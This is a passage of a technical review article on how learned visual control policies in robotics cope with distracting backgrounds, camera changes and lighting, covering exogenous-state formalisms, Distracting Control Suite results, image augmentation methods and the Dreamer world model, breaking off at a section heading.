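# Robustness of learned visual control to distractors, backgrounds and lighting

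## Images, latent states and variation that does not bear on the task

Learned visual control is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a neural network chooses a machine's actions from camera images. The network learns which action suits which image from recorded demonstrations or from trial and error, without hand-written rules for finding the objects in view. A well-known weakness of this approach is that most of what an image captures is irrelevant to the task, such as wallpaper, passers-by and the angle of the sunlight. If the network's actions come to depend on these details, it can fail when they change. It may also learn slowly because it uses some of its capacity to represent them.

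Suppose a robot arm has to push a cube to a marked spot on a table while a television plays behind it. A colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, but a dozen or so would describe the arm's joints, the cube and the spot. A network called an encoder first reduces the camera image to a shorter list of numbers. The system then combines this list with what it has kept from earlier images and actions to form the latent state, because a single image does not show how fast the cube is sliding. The policy, here another trained network, uses the latent state to choose the next motor command.

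Some systems add a world model, which predicts how the latent state will change after an action and often also predicts the reward, a number that scores progress on the task. The system can then simulate pushes before the arm moves. Many robot policies have no world model. In both designs, any information about the television that the encoder keeps in the latent state can influence the action, and a world model also has to predict that information.

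### The exogenous block Markov decision process

Nuisance variation is any change in the image that has no bearing on which action is best, and a distractor is a particular source of it, such as the television. The usual formal version comes from Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent in a changing world: at each step the agent takes an action and collects a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. They then split the state of the world in two. The endogenous state $s$ holds the arm, the cube and the spot. The exogenous state $\xi$ holds the television and everything else that runs by itself. The two parts start out independently of each other, and the transition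 factorises:

$$p(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

The next position of the cube depends on the present position and the push $a$, the next television frame depends on the present frame, and neither depends on the other. The camera image $x$ depends on both parts, $x \sim q(\cdot \mid s, \xi)$. The word "block" refers to a further assumption, that two different states never produce the same image, so a perfect encoder could recover $s$ from the image. The 2021 definition does not explicitly state a condition on the reward. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as $R(s, a)$, without $\xi$, so the best action depends on $s$ alone.

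The modeller chooses which variables go in $s$ and which go in $\xi$. Efroni and colleagues describe a walker beside a pond, with the walker's position in $s$ and the ducks, the ripples and the sunlight in $\xi$. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark of simulated robots with visual distractors, puts joint positions, velocities and the goal in $s$, and the camera viewpoint, the background and the robot's colour in $\xi$. Researchers still use the framework, for instance in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026).

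One advantage of discarding the exogenous state is that the encoder has fewer situations to tell apart. If the arm and cube have 1,000 distinguishable arrangements and the television has 10,000 frames, an encoder that keeps both must distinguish ten million situations, compared with 1,000 if it keeps only the arm and cube. Efroni and colleagues proved that, when the endogenous state $s$ evolves almost deterministically, the amount of data their algorithm needs grows with the number of endogenous states and does not depend directly on the number of exogenous ones.

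Real scenes break the assumptions in several ways, one of which is occlusion. If somebody stands between the camera and the cube, the distractor hides what the policy needs to see, and no encoder can recover it from that frame. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a world model that uses only the controllable part of its latent state for control, reports that its split of the latent state cannot handle occlusion.

The word "exogenous" is also imprecise, because something the robot cannot control may still matter to the task. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the content of an image by both controllability and relevance to the reward, which gives four groups. The cube is controllable and relevant. If a colleague keeps moving the marked spot, the spot is uncontrollable but highly relevant. A loose cable swinging from the arm is at least roughly controllable, but irrelevant. The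 television is neither controllable nor relevant. In the factorised model, $s$ has to include the moving spot because the reward depends on it.

### Lighting, and nuisances that respond to the robot

Daylight from a window fits the definition well, but the arm's shadow fits it badly because it moves whenever the arm does. *RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser definition, in which $s$ may influence the nuisance but the nuisance may not influence $s$ or the reward. The factor $p(\xi' \mid \xi)$ becomes $p(\xi' \mid \xi, s, a)$, and the other factor is unchanged. The best action still depends on $s$ alone, so a shadow still counts as a nuisance. Researchers have not settled on one definition. According to *AD3* (2024), the irrelevant part can respond to actions in one earlier model, but not in the exogenous block model and several later ones.

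The strict equation can still hold if $\xi$ contains only the lamp and the shadow is treated as something the lamp and arm together produce in the camera image. But a training method designed to capture whatever the actions influence will still capture the shadow along with the arm. This may do no harm, or even help, since the shadow indicates where the arm is, but it becomes a problem when someone moves the lamp.

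In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with a strong directional light that casts shadows as the robot moves. They tested three vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. On two easy tasks with a banana and a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in every trial and π0-FAST in 90 percent. The earlier π0 never succeeded under shadows, though it succeeded in 70 percent of trials in dim light.

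Dimming a room may also do little to darken the images a policy receives. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) ran four policies on a small real arm in normal light (about 520 lux) and low light (about 45 lux). The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. However, the front camera's images were only 3 percent darker in low light and the wrist camera's 19 percent darker, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. The result therefore does not show that the policies are robust to dark images. The front camera's images in normal light differed more in colour from the training images than those in low light did. They were 47 percent more saturated, even though Cowling had matched the room's brightness to that of the training sessions.

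The agent's actions affect some nuisances even more directly. *CIG* (2026), a study of exploration, gives the agent an action that replaces a patch of the image with unpredictable content but does not help with the task. The agent controls when the patch changes but not what appears in it. The cube-pushing robot would have the same problem if its arm could bump the television's remote control.

### How nuisances behave in time

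The equation places no restrictions on the dynamics of $\xi$, and different dynamics cause different problems. The television can illustrate four cases, in which an episode means one attempt at the task from start to finish.

| Behaviour | On the television | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within an episode | A still picture, perhaps a new one next time | $\xi' = \xi$ |
| Redrawn every frame | Static from a dead channel | $\xi$ drawn afresh at each step |
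| Moving predictably | A film on a loop | $\xi' = (\xi + 1) \bmod N$ |
| Correlated with the task in the training data | The weather report, on air whenever the operator demonstrates a push to the left | $\xi$ shares a cause with the actions |

Luo and colleagues describe a video background of $N$ frames with an exogenous state that is just the frame number. The distractor in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) is only partly predictable, because it keeps over nine tenths of its value at each step and adds fresh noise. Usage of the word "exogenous" also varies. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reserves it for noise that evolves over time and counts noise drawn independently in each frame as part of how the image forms.

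Many of the later results depend on these differences, and no single kind of nuisance is always the hardest. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), encoders that learned by predicting their own next latent state ignored a background that changed every frame, but when the background stood still, they lost track of the one moving dot that mattered. Luo and colleagues trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning and found roughly the reverse. Of six backgrounds, per-pixel noise redrawn at every step was the hardest, and grey videos were barely harder than a clean background. The two studies used different tasks and different training signals, and the difference in training signals probably matters more.

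Correlation with the task is a separate problem that can accompany any of the other three. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) notes that policies that learn from demonstrations can overfit to visual cues that happened to be present in them. A nuisance can also resemble the task. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) used natural videos as backgrounds, and a third of them showed the same or a similar robot moving independently behind the controlled one, so an encoder could not pick out the controlled robot just by looking for a robot shape.

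### Seen and unseen nuisance

Papers often conflate whether an agent can learn a task with distractors present and whether a trained agent keeps working when the distractors change. The test distractors come from the training distribution in the first case and from a different one in the second, while the task's dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and reward $R(s, a)$ stay the same in both. Luo and colleagues object that most earlier studies of their subject trained agents on one set of grey videos and tested them only on another, so a low score could mean either that the agent never learned well or that it learned well but did not transfer.

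One study tested learning with distractors separately from coping with unseen ones, using 14 camera-based tasks. With grey videos, switching to unseen footage reduced performance only slightly, even for a plain reinforcement learning method with no special protection. Unseen colour videos reduced it clearly more. Every method trained with still pictures struggled on new ones. The study's explanation is that a video gives the encoder many backgrounds during training and a still picture gives it only one, so nothing in the training data shows that the background can vary. Learning with distractors does not guarantee coping with new ones. Zhu and colleagues report that their encoder handled distractors during training but still needed adapting when the surroundings changed a lot.

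### Signals that train an encoder

An encoder keeps what its training signal pays for. Five signals cover nearly all the methods in use, alone or in combination:

- Reward: the network must predict rewards or choose actions that earn them, so the encoder keeps whatever indicates how well the task is going.
- Imitation: the network must reproduce a demonstrator's action, so the encoder keeps anything that helps to guess that action, accidental cues included.
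- Reconstruction: the network must redraw the input image from the latent state, so the encoder keeps whatever fills many pixels, and a large television fills more of them than a small cube.
- Latent prediction: the network must predict its own next latent state without redrawing any pixels, so the encoder keeps what is easy to predict, relevant or not.
- Inverse dynamics: the network must infer the action from the latent states before and after it, so the encoder keeps what the action visibly changed.

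None of these identifies exactly $s$. Rewards provide no information while they are the same everywhere, as they usually are until the robot touches the cube. Efroni and colleagues show that inverse dynamics can discard too much, because it may merge situations that differ in ways the agent controls. Latent prediction on its own has a degenerate solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same latent state and prediction is therefore perfect. This is the simplest form of collapse, and methods of this type need an extra term to prevent it.

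Combining reward prediction with latent-state prediction helps, but does not guarantee that an encoder discards distractors. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a latent state to predict the reward and the next latent state as accurately as the full history of images would. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the best such encoder groups histories by bisimulation, meaning that histories in one group have the same rewards and the same distribution over later groups. But an encoder that keeps the entire history, including distractors, also satisfies the theorem. They acknowledge this and discard distractors by separately limiting how much the latent state can hold.

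### Measuring what a latent state contains

Mutual information can measure how much a latent state records about the television. Written $I(A;B)$, it is the average number of bits that knowing one quantity saves in describing the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, define a nuisance as something that affects the data but has zero mutual information with the task, and they call a representation invariant if it has zero mutual information with the nuisance. They also show that if a latent state keeps all the image's information about the task, its information about a nuisance is at most its total information about the image minus the image's information about the task. For example, if the latent state has 12 bits of information about the image, and the image has 10 bits about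 the task, at most 2 bits can concern the television. This is the reasoning behind the information bottleneck, which limits how much the latent state may record about the image.

Mutual information measures association, so it cannot show whether an action controls a quantity or is only correlated with it. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, construct a case in which a hidden cause drives both the agent's actions and a distractor. If the hidden cause has a variance of 1, the action and distractor each copy it with noise of variance 0.1, and the action moves an arm with noise of variance 1, then the action shares about 1.26 bits with the distractor but only 0.54 with the arm it moves. They instead randomise the actions and see which quantities respond. In a simulated running task with many distractors, an agent that selected its inputs by mutual information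 reached a return of 33 (the total reward in one episode, out of a possible 1,000), compared with 63 for an agent that used every input and 436 for one that used the randomised test. The inputs were lists of numbers, so the experiment did not address the problem of finding such quantities in an image.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. It is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes from the first distribution with a code designed for the second, and it is zero only when the two are identical. World models use it to compare a forecast of the next latent state, made before the new image arrives, with the estimate made afterwards. If the television may cut to either of two equally likely scenes and the latent state records which, the divergence is one bit. The divergence is zero for a cube if the model forecasts its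 motion correctly and with certainty.

Both quantities are hard to compute for large networks, so experimenters usually use probes instead. A probe is a small predictor trained afterwards on frozen latent states to find out what they contain. The moving-dot experiments in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* used a single linear layer as the probe to recover the dot's position. One can train a second probe to name the television channel, and ideally it would do no better than chance. A successful probe proves that the information is there in a readable form, but not that the policy uses it. If a linear probe fails, the encoder may still store the information in a form that a linear layer can't read.

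Luo and colleagues use a measure that needs no extra predictor. For the latent state of one image, they compute the average distance to latent states for the same robot pose over other backgrounds ($P$) and the average distance to latent states for randomly chosen moments ($N$). The score $(N - P)/(N + P)$ reaches 1 when changing the background does not change the latent state. An encoder that encodes only the background scores around zero, because the randomly chosen moments differ in background too.

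## Simulated robots with moving backgrounds in the Distracting Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated machines that researchers use to compare reinforcement learning methods, which learn by trial and error from a reward. The tasks include making a two-legged figure walk, using a cart to swing a pole upright, and using a cup to catch a ball on a string. The lighting and background never change, so any change in the image is related to the task, and an agent can score well without learning to tell the robot from its surroundings.

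In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) made an early attempt at more realistic tests. They filled the black backgrounds of 16 Atari games with videos of driving cars. The agents failed completely in some games and scored only slightly worse in others. The researchers also tried random noise in four games, and it usually lowered scores less than the videos did.

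They also replaced the floor under some simulated robots with the same videos, but this hardly lowered the returns. To find out why, they replaced the entire camera image with noise, and two of the algorithms still learned policies as good as before. These policies ignored the camera and made movements that work without vision. So a good score with a distracting video in view may only mean that the task doesn't need vision.

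### How the suite is built

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, kept the physics of six control tasks and changed only what the camera sees. Their suite has three kinds of distractor, each with an adjustable strength:

- Colour: at strength $\beta$, between 0 and 1, each colour channel of every object starts at a random value within $\beta$ of the original.
- Camera: the camera moves away from its usual position and tilts. At strength 0.2 it can be up to 18 degrees off in each of three angles, and between 0.9 and 1.3 times its usual distance from the robot.
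- Background: up to 60 real videos play behind the robot, and the floor turns transparent in the tasks where it would hide them. Here the strength is the number of videos.

Each distractor can stay fixed for a whole episode or change smoothly during it. Background videos play forwards and then backwards, which avoids sudden cuts. The suite has no separate control for lighting. Colour changes are the closest equivalent, but they don't move the shadows.

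The suite is still in use. In November 2026, Freed and colleagues used it to compare methods, with background videos that the agents had not seen in training.

### How far the returns fell

Stone and colleagues tested two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt. Both train a network to estimate the total future reward from an action. SAC also trains a policy network to choose actions, while QT-Opt searches for the action with the highest estimate. They ran each algorithm unmodified, with randomly cropped training images (a method called RAD), and with averages over two random crops (DrQ). Without distractors, the unmodified versions reached average returns of 265 and 372 out of 1,000 after 500,000 simulation steps, and the versions with cropping reached 801 to 836.

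The agents were then tested with distractors, without further training. The best agents lost half their return at a colour strength of 0.6 and a camera strength of 0.2. Backgrounds did far more harm, and when a video was blended into the normal background, the agents lost half their return before the video made up a tenth of the mixture.

Training with distractors helped considerably with backgrounds and somewhat with camera movement, but hardly at all with colours. As the number of training videos grew, returns on those videos fell, while returns on 30 unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off.

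In the main benchmark, agents face all three distractors at once, in both training and testing. The easy version uses strengths of 0.1 and four videos, and the medium version uses 0.2 and eight videos. The table gives the return of QT-Opt with RAD as a fraction of its return without distractors. The "product" column shows what that fraction would be if the three distractors reduced return independently.

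| Version | Camera only | Colour only | Background only | Product | All three | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, fixed within an episode | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 317 |
| Easy, moving | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 343 |
| Medium, fixed within an episode | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 165 |
| Medium, moving | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 103 |

Colour changes alone reduced this agent's return by less than a tenth, possibly because recolouring an object leaves its outline in place, whereas a camera movement shifts every outline and a video adds new ones. SAC with RAD was less tolerant, keeping only 64 to 80 percent of its return when it trained and tested with colour changes.

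For every agent with cropping, and in every version, combining distractors did more damage than multiplying their separate effects would predict. One likely reason is that each distractor removes a cue that would help the encoder cope with the others. If only the background changes, the encoder can still find the robot by its colour or its place in the image. Colour changes and camera movement make those cues unreliable.

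The returns in the last row are also close to the minimum. As a control, Stone and colleagues trained agents with the camera facing backwards, so that they could see nothing relevant. In the medium version with moving distractors, agents with the normal view scored barely higher than the control agents. Distractors also changed the ranking of the algorithms, so a method's score on the clean tasks was a poor guide to how well it would handle them. With RAD, SAC scored 836 and QT-Opt 820 without distractors, but in the easy version with fixed distractors SAC fell to 182 and QT-Opt to 317.

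### How a reward-trained encoder comes to use the background

These agents get no reward for representing the background, so it may seem odd that it affects them. The explanation starts with the loss that trains the encoder. In a slightly simplified form, an agent like SAC takes a stored image $x$, the action $a$ it took, the reward $r$ it received and the next image $x'$, and minimises

$$L = \big(Q(x,a) - y\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(x', a')$$

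$Q$ is the network that estimates the value, including the encoder. The target $y$ is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation, where $a'$ is the agent's next action, $\gamma$ is a discount factor such as 0.99, and $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$. This loss does not distinguish the robot from the background, so the network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that brings its estimate closer to $y$.

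Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied observational overfitting, in which an agent comes to rely on image features unrelated to the underlying dynamics. Their first example was the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the agent earns reward by moving to the right. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent highlighted the timer in the corner and the clouds, which drift backwards as the character runs forwards. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer could still reach the target reward in training. When they covered the scoreboard and timer during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

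Suppose that a cart stands at a distance $s$ from a mark and has a single move, $a$, to reach it, with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(s-a)^2$. The encoder supplies the true distance, $x_0 = s$. A film is playing behind the cart, and by coincidence a cloud in the film is always at distance $s$ from the edge of the screen. This gives a second feature, $x_1 = s$.

The policy is a weighted sum, $a = w_0 x_0 + w_1 x_1$, and both weights start at zero. Because the two features are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. It stops when they add up to 1, with each at one half. The cart now reaches the mark every time. But if a new film has no such cloud, $x_1$ is zero and the cart stops halfway.

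Now suppose there are $m$ training films, each with its own coincidence: a cloud in one, a passing car in another. The true distance helps in all the films, but each coincidence helps in only one, so $w_0$ grows $m$ times as fast as any other weight. Training ends at

$$w_0 = \frac{m}{m+1}, \qquad w_1 = \dots = w_m = \frac{1}{m+1}$$

Training with four films still leaves a fifth of each move dependent on the background, and the cart stops 20 percent short when the film is new. Training with 60 films reduces the shortfall to less than 2 percent. More variety helps because it makes each chance link between background and movement less useful compared with the real cue.

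This is a one-dimensional case of a theorem by Song and colleagues, which also covers weights that start at random values, as they do in real networks. If a feature is missing from all the training films, training never corrects its weight, and the cart will react to that feature the first time it appears. This may be why unseen videos were so harmful to agents trained against the suite's normal background.

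The match with the suite is only partial. The suite's videos start at a random frame and run independently of the robot, so they can correlate with progress only briefly and by chance, in a limited amount of data. The formula also predicts that the error on new videos keeps shrinking as training videos are added, but Stone and colleagues saw the improvement level off.

Network design also matters. Song and colleagues gave several networks only the misleading part of the observation, so they could earn reward only by memorising the training levels. A small convolutional network could memorise 30 levels of a simple control problem but not 50, while a larger one with more layers could not memorise even two. In their experiments, larger networks often generalised better. Song and colleagues left open whether this also holds for methods that learn a value function from stored experience, such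 as SAC.

### Putting altered images into the loss

The cart example suggests a remedy, which is to show the network many versions of the same situation. Image augmentation does this by altering stored images before the network trains on them. Common alterations include:

- Random crops and shifts, which move the whole picture by a few pixels.
- Colour jitter, which adds noise to the hue, saturation and brightness.
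- Random convolution, which passes the image through an untrained network layer and so changes colours and textures.
- Random overlay, which blends the image with an unrelated photograph.

Four methods from 2020 and 2021 use such images at different points in training. In the table, "clean" means without strong alterations, although SODA and SVEA also apply small random crops or shifts throughout.

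| Method | Current image $x$ | Next image $x'$, in the target | Image that trains the policy | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Altered | Altered | Altered | None |
| DrQ | Altered, averaged over several versions | Altered, averaged over several versions | Altered | None |
| SODA | Clean | Clean | Clean | Match altered to clean images |
| SVEA | Clean and altered | Clean | Clean | None |

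*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAD, the simplest of these methods. RAD alters the images in each batch of stored experience and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. An agent usually sees several consecutive frames together so that it can judge speed, and RAD crops them all in the same way because otherwise the robot would seem to jump. On six DeepMind Control Suite tasks without distractors, RAD roughly quadrupled the returns of SAC. Of the alterations tried on the walking task, crops and shifts helped most.

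Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, showed that overfitting was already a problem on these clean tasks. With plain SAC, larger encoders did worse than smaller ones. With random shifts of up to four pixels, encoders of all sizes performed about equally well. Their method, DrQ, also averages over several altered versions $\tau_k(x')$ of the next image and $\tau_j(x)$ of the current one:

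$$y = r + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{Q}\big(\tau_k(x'), a'_k\big), \qquad L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(Q(\tau_j(x),a) - y\big)^2$$

DrQ averages its target value over two shifted versions of each image, which makes the target less dependent on any one shift. In the comparison by Stone and colleagues, however, DrQ did no better overall than the simpler RAD.

Training on slightly shifted images mainly makes the encoder robust to small changes in the robot's position, not to changes in the background. This fits the results on the suite, where cropping was essential for a good score but did not come close to solving the benchmark. Training the encoder to ignore backgrounds requires stronger alterations to the images, which can make training fail.

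### Why strong alterations can destabilise value learning

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, traced the failures to two causes. One is that the target $y$ depends on the network's own estimates. Suppose the next situation is worth 100, but the network estimates 70 when the overlaid photograph shows a forest and 130 when it shows a beach. The same stored experience then gives targets almost 60 points apart. The network trains on these errors, which carry over into later targets.

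The other cause is that the task is already hard to learn without alterations. If the network cannot fit the altered images well, their large errors dominate the updates and make its estimates worse even for clean images. Strong alterations are less risky in image classification because the target is a fixed label.

SODA avoids both problems by keeping altered images out of the reinforcement learning altogether. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, train the policy and the value network on clean images and alternate this with a separate task. The encoder receives an altered image, and a small additional network turns the result into a prediction $\hat{z}$. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, with its own small network, turns the clean version of the same image into a vector $z^\star$. After scaling both vectors to length 1, the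 training minimises

$$L_{\text{SODA}} = \lVert \hat{z} - z^\star \rVert^2$$

A collapsed encoder would also satisfy this loss. Hansen and Wang rely on reinforcement learning to discourage collapse, since a policy can't earn much reward from a constant latent state.

SVEA, the method of Hansen and colleagues, has no separate task. It uses altered images in the value estimate but computes the target only from the clean next image:

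$$L_{\text{SVEA}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(x,a) - y\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(\tau(x),a) - y\big)^2$$

Both versions of the image now have the same target, which does not depend on the choice of photograph. The policy trains on clean images and benefits indirectly through the shared encoder. DrQ can also reduce the variation by averaging over more altered images, but with random convolution it needed about six times as much computing time to match SVEA.

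Hansen and colleagues trained SVEA without distractors, then tested it on a slightly modified Distracting Control Suite. With weak distractors, it scored 42 percent higher than DrQ. They changed the suite because some tasks repeat each action for several simulation steps, so the agent sees fewer images and the distractors change more between images. This made tasks such as the cart and pole disproportionately hard in the original suite.

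### The designer has to choose the invariances

An alteration $\tau$ is safe only if it leaves the value of every action unchanged, meaning $Q(x,a) = Q(\tau(x),a)$. The algorithm can't check this because it isn't told in advance which parts of the image matter. The designer has to decide which alterations are safe, and can get this wrong in two ways.

Altering an image can remove information that the task needs. Colour jitter, for example, would be a poor choice if a robot had to pick the red block and leave the orange one. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that flips and rotations, which are harmless in object recognition, often fail to preserve the reward in control tasks.

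The alterations used in training can also fail to prepare the agent for the changes it will meet. Hansen and Wang tested agents trained in one fixed scene on new colours and on video backgrounds. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, SODA with random convolution scored 901 with new colours but only 363 with videos. With random overlays it scored 793 and 695. The overlays look nothing like a recoloured scene, yet they prepared the agent fairly well for one. Alterations can therefore help somewhat with changes they were not designed for, although it is hard to predict how much.

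In the tests above, a video replaced only the sky. When it also replaced the floor, the return of SVEA with overlays fell from 819 to 377 on the walking task and from 808 to 335 on the spinning task. Hansen and Wang suspect overfitting. They found that their comparison agents tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may be missing in the test.

### Randomised lighting and rendering

Domain randomisation varies the simulated scene itself instead of the finished image, giving each training episode different textures, colours, lamps or camera positions. It has an advantage over image augmentation for lighting because, when a lamp moves, the simulator can recompute the shadows and highlights to match the robot's shape, whereas colour jitter only changes pixel colours and leaves the old shadows in place. Stone and colleagues point out that randomised scenes can look like their distractors.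 However, the designer can produce as many randomised scenes as the training needs, whereas an agent has no control over the distractors it encounters.

More variety in the scene also makes the task harder to learn. Hansen and Wang trained SAC to push a cube with a simulated arm while the colours of the scene varied at random. This agent reached an average return of 9.3, compared with 14.5 for SAC trained in one fixed scene. They then tested the agents with new colours and random changes to the camera, lighting and textures. The agent trained with random colours scored 7.8, hardly better than the 7.2 of the agent trained in the fixed scene, while SODA with overlays scored 18.0. They tried only one way of randomising the scene, which did not vary the lighting during training.

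Hansen and colleagues ran a similar test with SVEA in 25 scenes that differed in lighting, colours, background and camera position. DrQ with small shifts pushed the cube successfully in 76 percent of attempts in the training scene and 26 percent in the new ones. When they added random convolution to DrQ, success in the training scene fell to 13 percent. SVEA with random convolution succeeded in 72 percent of attempts in the training scene and 48 percent in the new ones. Because the lighting always changed along with everything else, these figures do not show how much of the remaining drop was caused by lighting.

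This gap in the evidence lasted for years. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) notes that simulators such as RoboVerse could by then randomise lighting, background textures and camera positions, but that the work behind them had not included a systematic study of how each factor affects generalisation.

### Augmentation in 2025 and 2026

The image augmentations from 2020 are still in use. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) applies random overlay or random convolution to each training batch, with equal probability, and still compares its results with those of DrQ, SODA and SVEA. According to *DeGuV* (2025), augmentation still increases the amount of experience an agent needs, because it inevitably enlarges the range of images the agent has to learn from.

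Many researchers now combine augmentation with a second training signal, as SODA did. *Now You See That* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that walk using a depth camera, calls such signals essential for generalising further than augmentation alone allows. It also recommends augmentations that imitate a particular sensor's faults, such as noise that grows with distance. These suit a depth camera better than overlaid photographs do, but the designer still has to know the faults in advance.

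The Distracting Control Suite remains difficult for newer learning methods. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) used it to test LAPO, which infers actions from videos without action labels. Moving backgrounds cut LAPO's performance by a factor of 2.7, and all three distractors together by a factor of 4.4. A version that first divided the image into objects performed about 50 percent better than LAPO in both conditions, but it also did worse with more distractors.

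Augmentation can make a large difference on real robots. *Augmentron* (2026) replaced half of a robot's real training data with augmented data, keeping the total amount and the training schedule the same. In 150 attempts per condition, success with unfamiliar distractors rose from 18.0 to 45.3 percent, still less than half. Success in familiar conditions also rose, from 66.7 to 76.7 percent.

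## Dreamer, a world model trained to redraw the whole image

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement learning algorithms in which the policy trains inside a learned world model instead of in the real environment. Danijar Hafner and colleagues published the first version in 2020 and the third, DreamerV3, in 2023, and researchers still build on DreamerV3 in 2026. Most of the agents in the Distracting Control Suite experiments had only the reward, a single number per step, to shape their encoders. Dreamer adds a much richer signal by training the network to redraw each camera image from its latent state. This works well when the image shows little besides the robot, but it pushes the encoder to record clutter when the image is full of it.

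### How Dreamer learns

Dreamer's latent state at time $t$ has two parts. The first, $h_t$, is a memory of everything so far, and the second, $z_t$, is a random sample that describes what the memory could not settle in advance. Each time step has four stages:

1. A recurrent network updates the memory from the previous latent state and action, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. A second network forecasts $z_t$ from the memory alone, before the new image arrives. This forecast is the prior, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$.
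3. The encoder processes the new image $x_t$ and corrects the forecast. The corrected distribution is the posterior, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, and the system draws $z_t$ from it.
4. Three further networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to redraw the image, predict the reward $r_t$ and predict whether the episode continues, $c_t$.

All of these networks train together on stored experience. Leaving out some weights, the loss for one step is

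$$L = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior, trains the prior to forecast what the image will show and discourages the posterior from recording things that the prior cannot forecast. DreamerV3 weights these two effects separately and ignores the divergence when it is below 1 nat (about 1.4 bits), so the posterior can always record a little unpredictable information without penalty.

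The policy then trains on imagined sequences. The system starts from the latent state of a real image and repeats the first two stages without new images. At each step the policy picks an action, the prior supplies the next $z$, and the reward network scores the result. A value network estimates the total future reward, and the policy learns to choose actions that increase it.

Background information can therefore harm Dreamer in two ways. The reconstruction loss trains the model to encode the background in its latent state, and the prior then has to predict the background as well as the robot at every imagined step.

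### Counting the pixels

A 64 by 64 image has 4,096 pixels. If the robot covers 5 percent of them, it takes up about 205 pixels and the background about 3,900. A simple reconstruction loss, half the sum of the squared pixel errors, weights every pixel equally. If the average squared error per pixel starts out similar in both regions, reducing it by 1 percent in the background lowers the loss as much as reducing it by 19 percent on the robot.

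The divergence term does little to offset this. Suppose a television fills the background with one of two equally likely scenes, and every background pixel differs in brightness by 0.5 between them, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the latent state doesn't record which scene is on, the decoder does best by drawing the average, which is off by 0.25 at every background pixel. Over three colour channels, that adds about 365 to the reconstruction loss. Recording the scene adds only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, to the divergence. The same uncertainty about a robot foot of 20 pixels would add about 1.9 to the reconstruction loss. Recording either one lowers the total loss, but recording the background reduces the reconstruction loss by almost 200 times as much.

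A background that never changes is mostly harmless, because the decoder can store it in its weights. This may be why Dreamer does well on the standard DeepMind Control Suite.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, tested whether a moving background uses up a world model's capacity. They trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run, using world models of half, normal and double size. With a simple background, all three sizes scored about the same. With a complex background, scores were much lower but rose steadily with size. The cheetah was no harder to describe, so the extra capacity must have been going to the background. In another test, where the agent had to move a blue block among similar objects, Dreamer confused a yellow distractor with the target in its redrawn images.

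### What survives fifteen imagined steps

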